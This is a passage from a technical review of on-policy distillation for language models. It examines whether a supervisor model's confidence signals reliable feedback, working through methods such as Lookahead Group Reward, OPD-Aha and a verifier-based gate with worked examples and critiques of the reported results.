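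A supervisor can also firmly reject a bad token while being unsure which of several good ones should come next. The paper's bound on the size of the signal rules this out only by assuming that every token has a probability of at least one divided by the vocabulary size, but real models give most tokens far less than that.

### Lookahead Group Reward

The proposed remedy, Lookahead Group Reward, steers the student towards tokens after which the supervisor is more confident. It works as follows:

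1. The student writes a complete answer.
2. Wherever the student's own entropy exceeds 0.2, the algorithm takes the student's eight most likely tokens. This applies to 15–25% of positions early in training and about 10% later.
3. The algorithm adds each candidate to the prefix and reads the supervisor's highest next-token probability at the following position.
4. It subtracts the average of the eight values and divides by their standard deviation.
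5. It adds the resulting score to the ordinary signal for the token.

(The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would discourage confidence. Confidence rose during training, so this is presumably a slip in the formula.)

Suppose the student has only two candidates at the start of line four, "x" and "Wait". After "x" the supervisor gives an equals sign a probability of 0.99, and after "Wait" it gives a comma 0.90. The average is 0.945 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so "x" scores +1 and "Wait" scores −1. The ordinary signal for "Wait" in the earlier example was +3.40, which would stay positive after this deduction. But if the supervisor gave "Wait" the same probability as the student did, the ordinary signal would be zero, and the reward would discourage the correction. This happens even though the supervisor's confidence differs by only 0.09, and only over punctuation, because dividing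 by the standard deviation makes a small gap count as much as a large one.

With the 32-billion-parameter supervisor, the reward raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average over five mathematics contests and a coding benchmark from 45.78% to 48.35%. With two smaller supervisors, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average rose from 31.57% to 33.18%. For comparison, a publicly available version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, averaged 50.22%.

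The researchers expected the reward to help more when the student writes longer answers in training. These are averages over three years of AIME problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter student:

| Longest answer in training | Ordinary distillation | With the reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4 | 33.9 | −2.5 |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2 | 38.8 | +1.5 |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4 | 38.6 | +1.2 |
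| 39,000 tokens | 35.1 | 39.3 | +4.2 |

The gain is largest at 39,000 tokens, as predicted. The differences in the two middle rows are too close to zero to mean much. Each contest has 30 problems with eight answers per problem, so chance could easily move the difference between two of these averages by a couple of points. The paper gives no error bars, but one of its checks shows how large the chance variation can be. With the reward at a tenth of its normal weight, which should barely affect training, the student averaged 35.7, or 1.5 points below ordinary distillation.

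The choice of confidence measure mattered more than the theory suggests. Liu, Lou and colleagues write that ranking candidates by low entropy should agree with ranking them by top-token probability. When they used entropy in the reward, the student averaged 32.5, almost five points below ordinary distillation. The student also scored below ordinary distillation with two other measures, one based on perplexity and the other on the probability of the sampled token. If the gain came from steering the student to states where the supervisor is competent, any reasonable measure of confidence should have produced some of it.

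Raising the weight to ten times the normal value lowered the average to 31.8, and the student began to repeat itself, since repetition makes the next token easy to predict. Confidence therefore stops being a useful target when training weights it heavily. The researchers report that, at the normal weight, the supervisor gave the student's text higher probability and the confidence reward rose. Training optimizes for this directly, so these increases are weak evidence that supervision improved. A better test would be whether the supervisor succeeds more often when continuing from the new student's prefixes.

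### Does high confidence mean a familiar state?

The theoretical case for the reward is that higher confidence means the student's text is closer to text the supervisor handles well. Let P* be the supervisor's next-token distribution after a familiar prefix, and P its distribution after the student's prefix s. Liu, Lou and colleagues assume that the supervisor is smooth, meaning that its probabilities change by at most β times the distance d between two prefixes. Then

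$$\max_v P^*(v)-\max_v P(v)\;\le\;\max_v\big|P^*(v)-P(v)\big|\;\le\;\beta\, d$$

The inequality is correct, and it supports inferring distance from low confidence. If the supervisor's top probability is 0.95 after the familiar prefix and 0.60 after the student's, d must be at least 0.35/β.

The inequality doesn't let us infer closeness from high confidence. If the supervisor is just as confident after the student's prefix, the left side is zero, and the inequality holds for any distance. In the algebra example, the supervisor might assign probability 0.97 to the answer 9 when given 2x = 18, and 0.97 to −3 when given 2x = −6. The top probabilities are equal, so the left side is zero, but the middle term is about 0.97 because the supervisor has moved nearly all its probability to a different answer.

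Low confidence indicates that the student's text is far from familiar text only if the supervisor is confident on the nearest familiar prefix, which is the one in the inequality. The supervisor may be unsure there too. At the start of line two of an ordinary derivation, its top probability was 0.25 because four openings were equally good. A top probability of 0.25 after the student's text would then be no sign of distance.

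The method has to rank candidates, so the paper's appendix replaces the inequality with an approximate equality between differences in confidence and differences in distance. The proof doesn't justify this step without a further assumption, that confidence reliably falls as text becomes less familiar. That assumption may not hold, since the image classifiers that Hein and colleagues studied can become more confident far from their training data. The reward may still work in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from the benchmark results.

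### Four other uses of the signal

Other methods do not depend on which tokens the student chose, and instead change how training treats the supervisor's feedback. Jin and colleagues add a second loss where the supervisor is uncertain. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) stops the feedback partway through an answer. Wang and colleagues cut only failed answers, at a point they derive from entropy, and Hou and colleagues reject whole turns in agent tasks.

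| Use of the signal | Supervisor and student | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss at uncertain tokens | Qwen3-8B, 4B base student | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| Stop when the supervisor's preferences flatten | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.7B student | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| Cut failed answers early | Qwen3-4B with the solution, Qwen3-4B without it | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| Reject the least confident turns | 27B and 9B models from the Qwen3.5 family | 53.7 | 59.5 |

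The benchmarks differ, so only the gap within each row is meaningful. The first three rows are averages over mathematics problems, with ordinary distillation or self-distillation as the baseline. The last row is the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, with plain replay as the baseline. The method tested in that row makes two other changes besides rejecting turns.

### More feedback where the supervisor is uncertain

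Jin and colleagues' Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation keeps the usual reverse KL loss at every token, so it doesn't discount uncertain feedback. Where the supervisor's entropy exceeds 0.8, which happens at 15–20% of tokens, it adds forward KL over the supervisor's 16 most likely tokens. This trains the student to cover the whole range of options that are plausible under the supervisor's distribution.

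Their reason is that reverse KL makes the student too narrow. A student distilled in the ordinary way had an entropy of at least 1.0 at only 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 18.5% for its supervisor. They also trained a toy student to match a fixed distribution over 80 tokens. The student's most probable token changed about 7 times during training when the target was sharply peaked and 84 times when the target was flat. Reverse KL thus gives an unstable signal at uncertain tokens even when the target is correct.

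Across three student sizes, the method raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The larger gain in the second measure is consistent with the student keeping more variety in its solutions.

Jin and colleagues ran a good control, applying the extra loss at a random 20% of tokens. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks for the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

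| Where forward KL applies | Average accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Random 20% of tokens | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| All tokens | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Tokens with high supervisor entropy | 31.7 | 50.7 |

Choosing the tokens by entropy gave an average accuracy 2.3 points higher than choosing them at random. On best-of-eight accuracy, applying the extra loss to every token worked just as well as choosing tokens by entropy. A general bonus for keeping the student's entropy high gave an average accuracy of 30.2, so making the student more random doesn't explain the gain by itself.

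This is the clearest evidence that the supervisor's uncertainty is informative, but it mostly reflects a choice between several acceptable continuations. Dropping feedback at the same tokens would discard the feedback that this method benefited from strengthening. The benefit may also depend on the setting. When Wang and colleagues used a copy of the student with access to the reference solution as the supervisor, the method scored 2.9 points below ordinary self-distillation with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.6 below with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.0 above with an 8-billion-parameter model.

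*SEAD* uses the entropy of both the supervisor and the student to sort tokens into groups, and about half of all tokens then contribute nothing to training. It reports an average gain of 4.8 points over ordinary distillation on six mathematics benchmarks with OLMo-3 models. The method also moves gradually from forward to reverse KL and introduces problems from easy to hard. In its ablations, these parts help more together than separately, so the 4.8 points can't be credited to entropy alone.

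### Stopping partway through an answer

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues start from the observation that late in an answer, the supervisor still disagrees with the student, but its scores vary much less from token to token. In one example, the standard deviation of these scores fell from 2.08 to 0.61 as the two models' log-probabilities became almost perfectly correlated. Both models were following the same accumulated text. The supervisor may still have been confident, since a supervisor that has accepted the student's error will also agree with what comes next.

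Their rule therefore uses a margin instead. At each position, it takes the student's four most likely tokens and measures the gap between the two highest log-probabilities the supervisor gives them. It averages this margin over each sentence and finds the single point that best divides the answer into a higher level and a lower one. It accepts the drop only if two levels fit clearly better than a constant. With 50 sentences, the split has to remove about 14% of the squared variation. Training then ignores everything after the drop and scales up the rest so that the answer keeps its total weight.

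A large margin, like low entropy, doesn't mean that the feedback is right. If the second most likely candidate had a probability of 0.01, the margin for "−3" after the lost sign would be about 4.6. The margin between two equally good ways to start line two would be zero.

The experiments include controls both at random and by position. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

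| Where feedback stops | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 36.8 |
| The rule's stopping points, shuffled among answers | 38.0 |
| After 1,024 tokens | 38.7 |
| After 2,048 tokens | 39.3 |
| After 4,096 tokens | 39.4 |
| After 8,192 tokens | 38.6 |
| At the drop in margin | 40.1 |

Every way of stopping early did better than never stopping, even when the stopping points were shuffled among the answers. Shuffling them lowered the score by 2.1 points, so it matters which answer gets which stopping point. But the best fixed length came within 0.7 points of the full rule without using the supervisor's probabilities.

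Even that margin is uncertain. The researchers chose four candidate tokens because this gave the best average score. With 2, 16 or 32 candidates, the rule scored between 38.7 and 39.3, no better than a good fixed length. They also chose the best fixed length by its score, so that result may be inflated too. The results for larger students are a fairer comparison because both settings had already been chosen. The rule beat a cut at 2,048 tokens by 1.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter student and by 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Across the three student sizes, the cut at 2,048 tokens alone achieved about two thirds of the rule's total gain over ordinary distillation.

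Most of the benefit thus seems to come from concentrating on the beginning of the answer. Half of the stopping points fall within the first 13% of the text, and when the text is cut at 13%, the rescaling gives each token kept almost eight times its usual weight. The paper's examples also suggest that the rule often removes text that is merely redundant. In one, the student has already argued correctly that a limit is zero, then repeats the argument with several false starts. In another, it has reached the right probability, one half, and spends the rest of the answer doubting it. Stopping once the student has reached the right answer avoids training it on this repetition and doubt, which helps whether or not the supervisor's feedback on that text is correct.

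### Cutting only the failed answers

Wang and colleagues use the supervisor's entropy to decide how much of an incorrect answer should receive feedback. Before training, they compute the supervisor's average entropy up to each position in every answer, then average these values separately over correct and incorrect answers. The two curves nearly coincide at first, but later the curve for incorrect answers is higher. The cut-off for every incorrect answer is the last point where the curves cross, at 100 tokens. Incorrect answers get feedback up to the cut-off, with reverse KL, and correct answers get feedback on every token, with forward KL.

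The separation of the curves is evidence that the supervisor is less confident on text that is going wrong, at least on average. But the method depends little on this, because a verifier identifies the failed answers and entropy supplies one number that all of them share. Wang and colleagues average entropy over the whole prefix because they consider the entropy of a single token too erratic to show how reliable the supervisor is. That counts against using single-token entropy to judge individual pieces of feedback.

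The researchers also trained with other cut-offs, and the score peaked at 100 tokens but changed little nearby. A developer could have found this value by trying several lengths. The cut keeps only the first 1% of an incorrect 10,000-token answer, but that answer still carries as much weight as a correct one because the method averages the loss over the tokens it keeps. These openings evidently matter, since scores dropped when the researchers used forward KL on them instead of reverse KL. Comparing this method with one that drops failed answers entirely would show how much the openings contribute.

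Extending the cut to correct answers lowered the scores, as did removing it from failed ones. So the gain doesn't come simply from training on less text. But the verifier determines which answers to cut, and the experiment doesn't test whether the supervisor's confidence could have done so instead. The strongest competing method, which weights feedback by position, scored 43.3, 63.1 and 65.4 for the three model sizes, compared with 44.4, 64.9 and 66.4 for the full method.

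### Rejecting whole turns in agent tasks

In the replay method of Hou and colleagues, the student writes one turn after a saved history and trains on it only if it passes a gate. The gate scores each turn by averaging the supervisor's top-token probability over the turn's tokens, then rejects the lowest-scoring turns, which make up a fixed fraction of each batch. A rejected turn has no effect on the student, but its history stays available for another attempt. Hou and colleagues credit the idea to SAGE-OPD, an earlier method that weights an agent's turns by the supervisor's confidence and uses feedback from the environment to choose where the supervisor intervenes.

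The score is based on the supervisor's most probable token at each position, whatever the student wrote. This suits distillation because a turn can still score highly when the supervisor confidently assigns more probability to tokens other than the student's. However, averaging hides low confidence on a few tokens, as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities does, even if one of those tokens determines which file to edit.

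Because the cut-off is relative, the gate drops the same share of turns however good or bad the batch is. With a rejection rate of 20%, it drops two turns out of ten even if all the feedback is sound, and keeps eight even if all of it is wrong. A relative cut-off needs no calibration and keeps the amount of training predictable, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining feedback is sound. Hou and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for certainty "rather than response correctness".

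The complete method's 59.5% doesn't show how much the gate contributes. Two other changes separately improved on plain replay's 53.7%: letting the student open some of the saved histories raised it to 55.1%, and choosing turns in hindsight raised it to 57.3%. Adding those two gains would give 58.7%, leaving less than a point for the gate. Gains rarely add exactly, so this is only a rough estimate. Comparing the gate with one that rejects the same fraction of turns at random would be a better test.

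Even if the confidence gate won that comparison, the rejected feedback could have been noisy rather than wrong. To find out, researchers could match turns where the supervisor is confident with turns where it is unsure, drawn from similar tasks at similar depth, then let the supervisor take over from each and count how often it completes the task. They would also need to check the supervisor's token scores on the same turns.

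## When is the supervisor confident and wrong?

Rejecting low-confidence feedback removes only the errors a supervisor makes while unsure. Confident errors get through, and each one harms the student more. Suppose at some state the student gives the right next token a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.60. The table shows the signals, log π_T − log π_θ, from two supervisors that prefer the wrong token.

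| | Student | Confident supervisor | Signal | Unsure supervisor | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right token | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 | 0.40 | +0.29 |
| Wrong token | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.46 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

The unsure supervisor prefers the wrong token less strongly than the student does, so its feedback still improves the student. The confident supervisor pushes the student towards the error, and pushes much harder. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, give the average update to a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) as

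$$\Delta z(v)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\big(A(v)-\bar A\big)$$

where A(v) is the signal for token v and Ā is the average signal over the tokens the student might write. If a single third token takes the leftover probability, a step of size one moves the log-odds of the wrong token over the right one by +1.29 with the confident supervisor and −0.19 with the unsure one. One confident error therefore cancels about seven helpful updates.

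Weighting each update by the supervisor's top-token probability makes this worse. It multiplies the harmful update by 0.95 and each helpful one by 0.50, so the harmful update now cancels about 13 helpful ones. A gate that required a confidence of at least 0.8 would keep the harmful update and discard the helpful ones.

Weighting by confidence can still help if confident feedback is usually right. A supervisor that gave 0.95 to the right token and 0.02 to the wrong one would move the log-odds by 1.84 in the right direction. Assuming moves in both directions matter equally, feedback this confident helps on balance if it is right at more than 41% of such states.

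### Confidence in the supervisor's own answers

*Verify Before You Distill* measured how well a supervisor's confidence predicts its reliability on complete answers. Supervisors answered 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts ten times each, and reliability on a prompt was defined as the share of the ten answers that passed a verifier. The AUROC for using confidence to identify prompts with a pass rate of at least 0.7 was 0.73 on mathematics and 0.51 on code. The code questions used in training ask for the output of a given program, or for an input that would produce a given output.

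On prompts where fewer than half of the ten answers passed, the researchers also checked the most confident answer. It was wrong 84% of the time on code and 61% on mathematics. These figures are less bad than they sound, because at most four of the ten answers to each prompt were right, so an answer picked at random would be wrong at least 60% of the time. Confidence probably did help on mathematics, since a random pick would do as well as the most confident answer only if the supervisor got four answers right on nearly every prompt in the group.

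Random choice would also give the 84% on code if the supervisor averaged 1.6 right answers in ten. The paper doesn't report that average, so we can't tell from the 84% whether confidence was useless or misleading. But the 84% and the AUROC of 0.51 together give little reason to trust the supervisor's confidence on code. The researchers concluded that a verifier should check the supervisor's answers before its feedback is used for training.

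This diagnostic covers only answers the supervisor wrote itself from the prompt. The supervisor's confident errors on those answers come from the limits of its own ability. On a student's partial answer, it can also adopt the student's errors, and its confidence may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty. A developer therefore can't infer from an AUROC of 0.73 on whole problems how well confidence would sort the states within a student's solution.

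### How an inherited error comes to look certain

In the algebra example, the supervisor gives a probability of 0.02 to losing the minus sign in line three, and 0.97 to x = −3 once the sign is lost. Before the student writes line three, the chance that the supervisor would reach −3 by this route is 0.02 × 0.97, or about 0.019. After the student drops the sign, the chance is 0.97, because the unlikely step has already happened and the rest is ordinary algebra. The supervisor's probabilities never implied that −3 was a likely answer to the original problem.

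The very low probability that the supervisor gave the student's token in line three was therefore a warning, but the supervisor's confidence score in line four does not reflect it. A developer could check for earlier tokens that the supervisor rated as very unlikely, but this would miss errors that the supervisor also rated as plausible when they happened.

Later lines can make a correction even less likely. In a hypothetical example, a predictor only has to guess what an unknown author will write next. Half of all authors check their work and correct a slip with probability 0.60 on each later line, and the other half never check.

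| Lines since the slip without a correction | Chance that the author checks | Predicted chance of a correction in the next line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This predictor is perfectly calibrated about what such authors write. With each uncorrected line, it assigns a higher probability to the error standing, because the line is evidence that the author doesn't check. The comparison is only partial, since supervisors have had further training to give right answers. But it fits the finding in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* that half of the supervisor's failures late in a wrong rollout repeated the student's answer. It would also explain why the same supervisor can often point out the error when prompted to look for one.

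A model's own text can increase its certainty in a similar way. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) took states from student rollouts and had the supervisor and the student each continue from them. The supervisor's entropy fell steadily along its own continuation, with no comparable fall along the student's. Both continuations started from the same state, so the difference must come from the text written after it. A supervisor that makes a mistake and keeps writing may therefore appear more confident at the end than it did when it made the mistake.

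However, a supervisor is sometimes uncertain on unfamiliar text. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a supervisor entropy of 2.86 on prefixes from a later batch of student text, about the same as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Entropy was lower on the coherent text from the beginning of training. The two findings are compatible if confidence mainly tracks how predictable the text is, since the next token is harder to guess in garbled text than in a tidy derivation with one wrong sign. If so, a confidence gate should be better at catching rambling than at catching mistakes in otherwise coherent text.

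### Losing sight of the evidence

The clearest demonstration that a supervisor's preference can move towards a student's error comes from questions about images. *OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out to improve a method in which the supervisor gets extra evidence, such as a high-resolution view of the relevant part of the picture, while the student gets only the ordinary image.

Qiu and colleagues gave the supervisor increasingly long prefixes of rollouts in which the student had misread the image. For each prefix, they compared the supervisor's length-adjusted log-likelihoods for the right answer and the student's wrong answer. The supervisor favoured the right answer when the prefix was short. This preference weakened as the prefix grew, and near the midpoint of the response the supervisor began to favour the wrong answer, even though its input included the detailed view throughout.

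This compares two answers, so it doesn't show how confident the supervisor was in either one. The researchers also selected failed rollouts, but accumulated error is the condition of interest here, and problem difficulty can't easily explain a preference that reverses on the same questions.

The supervisor's predictions also moved closer to the student's, so the signal shrank along with the supervisor's preference for the right answer. Training reinforces an inherited error if the supervisor is surer of the wrong token than the student is, and leaves it uncorrected if the two are equally sure, because the signal is then zero. A rule that treats feedback as reliable where supervisor and student agree would accept it in both cases. Song and Zheng similarly point out that a trust region built from the two models' probabilities measures agreement between their predictions, not correctness.

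Qiu and colleagues found that the image was still influencing the supervisor. They ran it twice on the same prefix, once with the detailed view and once with a blank image of the same average colour, and took the difference in log-probability for each token:

$$u(v)=\log p^{+}(v)-\log p^{0}(v)$$

Here p⁺ is the prediction with the view and p⁰ the prediction with the blank. Even late in a wrong rollout, this difference favoured the right answer. Their method, OPD-Aha, exaggerates it to build a new training target:

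$$q(v)\;\propto\;p^{+}(v)\left(\frac{p^{+}(v)}{p^{0}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose that with the view, the supervisor assigns probability 0.10 to the right answer and 0.85 to the wrong one, and that with the blank it assigns 0.05 and 0.90. It is confident in the wrong answer both times, but the view doubles the probability of the right one. With β = 4, the value in the main experiments, the right answer's weight becomes 0.10 × 2⁴ = 1.60 and the wrong one's becomes 0.85 × 0.944⁴ = 0.68. This changes the odds from 8.5 to 1 for the wrong answer to about 2.4 to 1 for the right one.

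Accuracy over six visual benchmarks was 4.0 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter student and 3.2 points higher for a 9-billion-parameter one than with ordinary distillation from the same kind of supervisor. The students also began to interrupt themselves with words such as "wait". The new target lowered the probability of such words, but it lowered the probability of continuing the error by more.

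The supervisor's confidence in a wrong answer therefore doesn't show that it lacks the information to reject that answer. OPD-Aha can recover this information because the evidence is a separate input that a developer can blank out. In the algebra example, however, the only evidence is the equation and the student's working, and removing the equation would leave no problem to solve. A similar comparison might be possible if the supervisor has a reference solution in its prompt.

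### Near-certain scores for failing solutions

Process reward models output their confidence as a score for each partial solution, which researchers can compare with the actual success rate at the same prefix. Park and colleagues did this for Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM by subtracting the measured success rate from the score. They plotted the errors on MATH500, which resembles the models' training data, and on AIME problems, which are harder and don't resemble it.

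Some of the plots have a noticeable peak at an error of about 1.0. An error that large is only possible if the score was close to 1 and the model that continued the solution almost never got it right, so some of the overestimates are confident errors.

Park and colleagues use the scores to decide how many continuations to sample, which gives a concrete idea of the cost. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the number needed to get at least one success with probability C is

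$$n=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For C = 0.95, a score of 0.9 calls for two continuations. If the true rate is 0.3, two continuations include a right answer only 51% of the time, and it would take nine to reach the target. Since the overestimates are largest on hard problems, the system stops early where it needs the most attempts.

These measurements come closest to this section's question because they pair a score with a success rate at each partial solution. But a reward model is trained to judge solutions, while a supervisor's top-token probability isn't meant to estimate success, so there is no reason to expect that probability to be a better estimate than the reward model's score.

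### Unsure and usually right

The opposite mistake is to discard feedback because the supervisor is unsure. In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty marks bad feedback, using Qwen3-4B as both supervisor and student. The student was given only the problem, while the supervisor's prompt also included the right answer.

One study examined positions where the supervisor's entropy was high in student solutions that had reached the right answer. At each position, the supervisor's preferred next tokens were inserted separately into the student's solution, and the student continued alone. If the continuations failed, the supervisor's suggestions at that position were counted as unreliable. If they still reached the right answer, the uncertainty reflected a choice among several good ways to continue.

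Of 279 such positions, across 61 problems, 271 were harmless and 8 were unreliable. A gate that rejected all of them would have thrown away 34 good pieces of feedback for every bad one. Entropy also did little to single out the eight:

| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's entropy | 0.51 | 0.50–0.84 |
| Entropy over the 16 most likely tokens | 0.57 | 0.51–0.72 |
| How early the position comes in the solution | 0.83 | 0.66–0.95 |

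When the researchers plotted failure rates against entropy, the curves were nearly flat. Two more elaborate measures of uncertainty reached only 0.51 and 0.54.

With only eight failures, the interval for entropy extends to 0.84, so the data don't rule out that entropy is about as good a predictor as position. The study also considered only positions where entropy was high, which removed most of the variation in entropy. A test that included confident positions might have given entropy a higher AUROC and shown confident errors, which this design could not detect.

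Failures clustered early in the solution, which seems to contradict the evidence that supervisors get worse as a student's text grows longer. The results probably differ because Liu, Wang and colleagues used only correct rollouts. Late in a correct rollout, most of a sound solution is already written, so a single odd token can do little harm. Their method gives later tokens more weight, and it raised scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 by about one point each. On incorrect rollouts, the same weighting would emphasise the text where supervisors do worst.

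### Confidence and accuracy on the same student text

A direct test would record the supervisor's confidence at many student-written states, have the supervisor finish the solution several times from each, and compare its confidence with how often it reaches the correct answer. A brief search found no study that does this. Wang and colleagues come closest. They measured both the supervisor's continuation accuracy and its entropy along student rollouts, but averaged each measure over all correct or all incorrect rollouts.

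The higher average entropy found late in incorrect rollouts can hide many confident errors. Suppose the supervisor's entropy averages 0.30 at late states in correct rollouts. In incorrect rollouts, it continues from the student's error at 60% of late states, with an entropy of 0.10, and is unsure how to continue at the other 40%, with an entropy of 1.00. The average for incorrect rollouts is then 0.46, but a gate that admits feedback only when entropy is below 0.30 would still admit it at the 60% of states where the supervisor is confidently wrong.

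The curves that Liu, Lou and colleagues plotted against prefix length leave the same gap, because they also average over states. Someone who has already run takeovers to measure continuation accuracy could fill it with one extra pass to compute the supervisor's probabilities at those states. Plotting accuracy against those probabilities, separately for prefixes of similar length, would show whether confidence helps predict accuracy once position is known.

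### Which errors the student picks up

A supervisor's confident error does lasting harm only if the student learns it. Under reverse KL, whether the student learns it depends heavily on how often the student already makes the error, because the update to each token is proportional to the student's probability for that token. In the opening example, the student gave the wrong token a probability of 0.60, so the supervisor's preference for it had nearly its full effect.

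Li, Jiang and colleagues taught supervisors to make a specific mistake. The task was to score eight items in a list, and the supervisors learned to close the list one item early in about 20% of their samples. The students almost never did this initially. After 42 training steps, reverse KL had raised the students' error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, while forward KL had raised it by 13 to 23. The contrast held for supervisors that made the mistake in 2% to 78% of samples, so under reverse KL, even a supervisor that usually made the mistake did not pass it on within that time.

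By contrast, Qwen3 students that already shared the supervisor's mistake, closing the list early in as few as 0.11% of samples, rose to at least half of the supervisor's rate in the same 42 steps. Starting without the error gave less protection in longer training, and 3 of 8 runs that began without it acquired it within 210 steps. Some of these errors are easy to miss because the Qwen3 students' most likely output stayed correct, and the mistake appeared only in randomly sampled outputs.

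Inherited errors begin in text that the student wrote. The student makes them often enough that they appear in its rollouts, so reverse KL offers little protection when the supervisor assigns them high probability. Adding forward KL could also weaken the protection against other errors. Mixtures with as little as 5% forward KL transmitted the list error, so methods that add forward KL to teach students more of the supervisor's alternatives may also teach them more of its rare mistakes.

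Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, looked for the effect on accuracy by concentrating training on a student's weak points. They distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 904 problems that it solved at most three quarters of the time. All eight training configurations they counted scored below the untrained student, even though the divergence between student and supervisor kept falling. Training with the same code raised a smaller student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

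The statistical test gives p = 0.0078 for eight declines out of eight, but it treats the results as independent even though most come from the same 30 AIME problems. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations, and a baseline that was high by chance would make every method look harmful. Three repeats of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The experiment also didn't measure the supervisor's confidence, so it can't show that confident errors caused the declines.

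## Can feedback be checked or repaired without relying on confidence?

A developer who can check final answers doesn't need to measure the supervisor's confidence, and can instead let it attempt each problem and use its feedback only where it succeeds. Alternatively, the developer can improve poor feedback on a student's states by training the supervisor on such states or giving it extra information. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026. Nearly all of these methods need correct answers, but they use them at different points.

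### Three attempts and a verifier

After finding that confidence barely predicted the supervisor's reliability on code, the researchers behind *Verify Before You Distill* built a gate called TGOPD (Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation). It works as follows for each prompt:

1. While the student writes its answers, the supervisor writes three of its own.
2. A verifier checks the supervisor's answers.
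3. If at least two are right, the student trains on the supervisor's token scores as usual.
4. Otherwise, training ignores those scores and uses reinforcement learning. The verifier marks each student answer 1 or 0, and the signal for every token in an answer is that mark minus the average mark.

If one of four student answers is right, its tokens get +0.75 and the tokens of the other three get −0.25. If all four are wrong, every token gets zero, so the student learns nothing from the prompt. Among mathematics prompts that failed the gate, 79% got a mix of right and wrong answers from a 4-billion-parameter student, and 85% did from a 35-billion-parameter one.

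A supervisor with true success rate p passes the gate with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table compares this with some rules based on five attempts.

| True success rate | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 6% | 0% |
| 40% | 35% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 65% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 33% |

In 35% of cases, the gate passes a supervisor that is right only 40% of the time, and in 10% it rejects one that is right 80% of the time. Two more attempts reduce these errors only a little, but the errors are due to chance and shrink as the number of attempts grows. Reading a supervisor's confidence more often doesn't help if the supervisor is confidently wrong.

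In ordinary distillation, the supervisor's processors are mostly idle because scoring a text takes much less time than writing it, so the attempts add relatively little training time. The gate raised the processors' average use from 9.8% to 78.9% in one run with the smaller student. In a code run with the larger student, each training step took 5.9% longer.

### What the gate gained

The researchers trained separate students for mathematics, code and instruction following. Each supervisor was a copy of the student's starting model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning in that domain. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

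| | 4-billion-parameter models | 35-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 45.91 | 58.74 |
| Ordinary distillation | 54.57 | 62.44 |
| TrOPD | 56.51 | 62.66 |
| TGOPD | 56.67 | 63.53 |
| Supervisors | 57.59 | 64.94 |

The gate beat ordinary distillation by 2.10 and 1.09 points. TrOPD, which uses no verifier and treats each token according to how well the two models' predictions agree, came within 0.16 points of the gate at the smaller scale. At the larger scale it trailed by 0.87 points, entirely because of one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench. On that benchmark, the untrained student scored 60.0, ordinary distillation 60.2, TrOPD 57.8 and TGOPD 64.0, compared with 62.7 for the supervisor.

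The paper links the gains on code to confidence being a weak signal there. This fits the results for the larger models, but with the smaller ones the gate produced a larger gain on mathematics (2.47 points) than on code (2.00), even though confidence was much more informative on mathematics.

The supervisors in the bottom row started from the same model as the students, learned from the verifier alone, and scored higher on average. They are also no larger than the students, so a developer who cares about one domain could simply use the supervisor. The gate makes more sense for combining several specialists in one student, where it raised the average from 53.40 to 54.54 at the smaller scale and from 60.99 to 61.94 at the larger.

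It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from withholding bad feedback. In one test, the researchers dropped the supervisor's scores on prompts that failed the gate and did not replace the scores.

| Average score | Ordinary distillation | Scores dropped | Reinforcement learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
| Mathematics, 35B | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
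| All domains, 4B | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
| All domains, 35B | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

Dropping the scores improved results by between 0.07 and 1.57 points. For the larger mathematics student, nearly all the gain came from the reinforcement learning. Closing the gate on the same number of randomly chosen prompts would show whether the rest came from removing wrong feedback or just from using less feedback.

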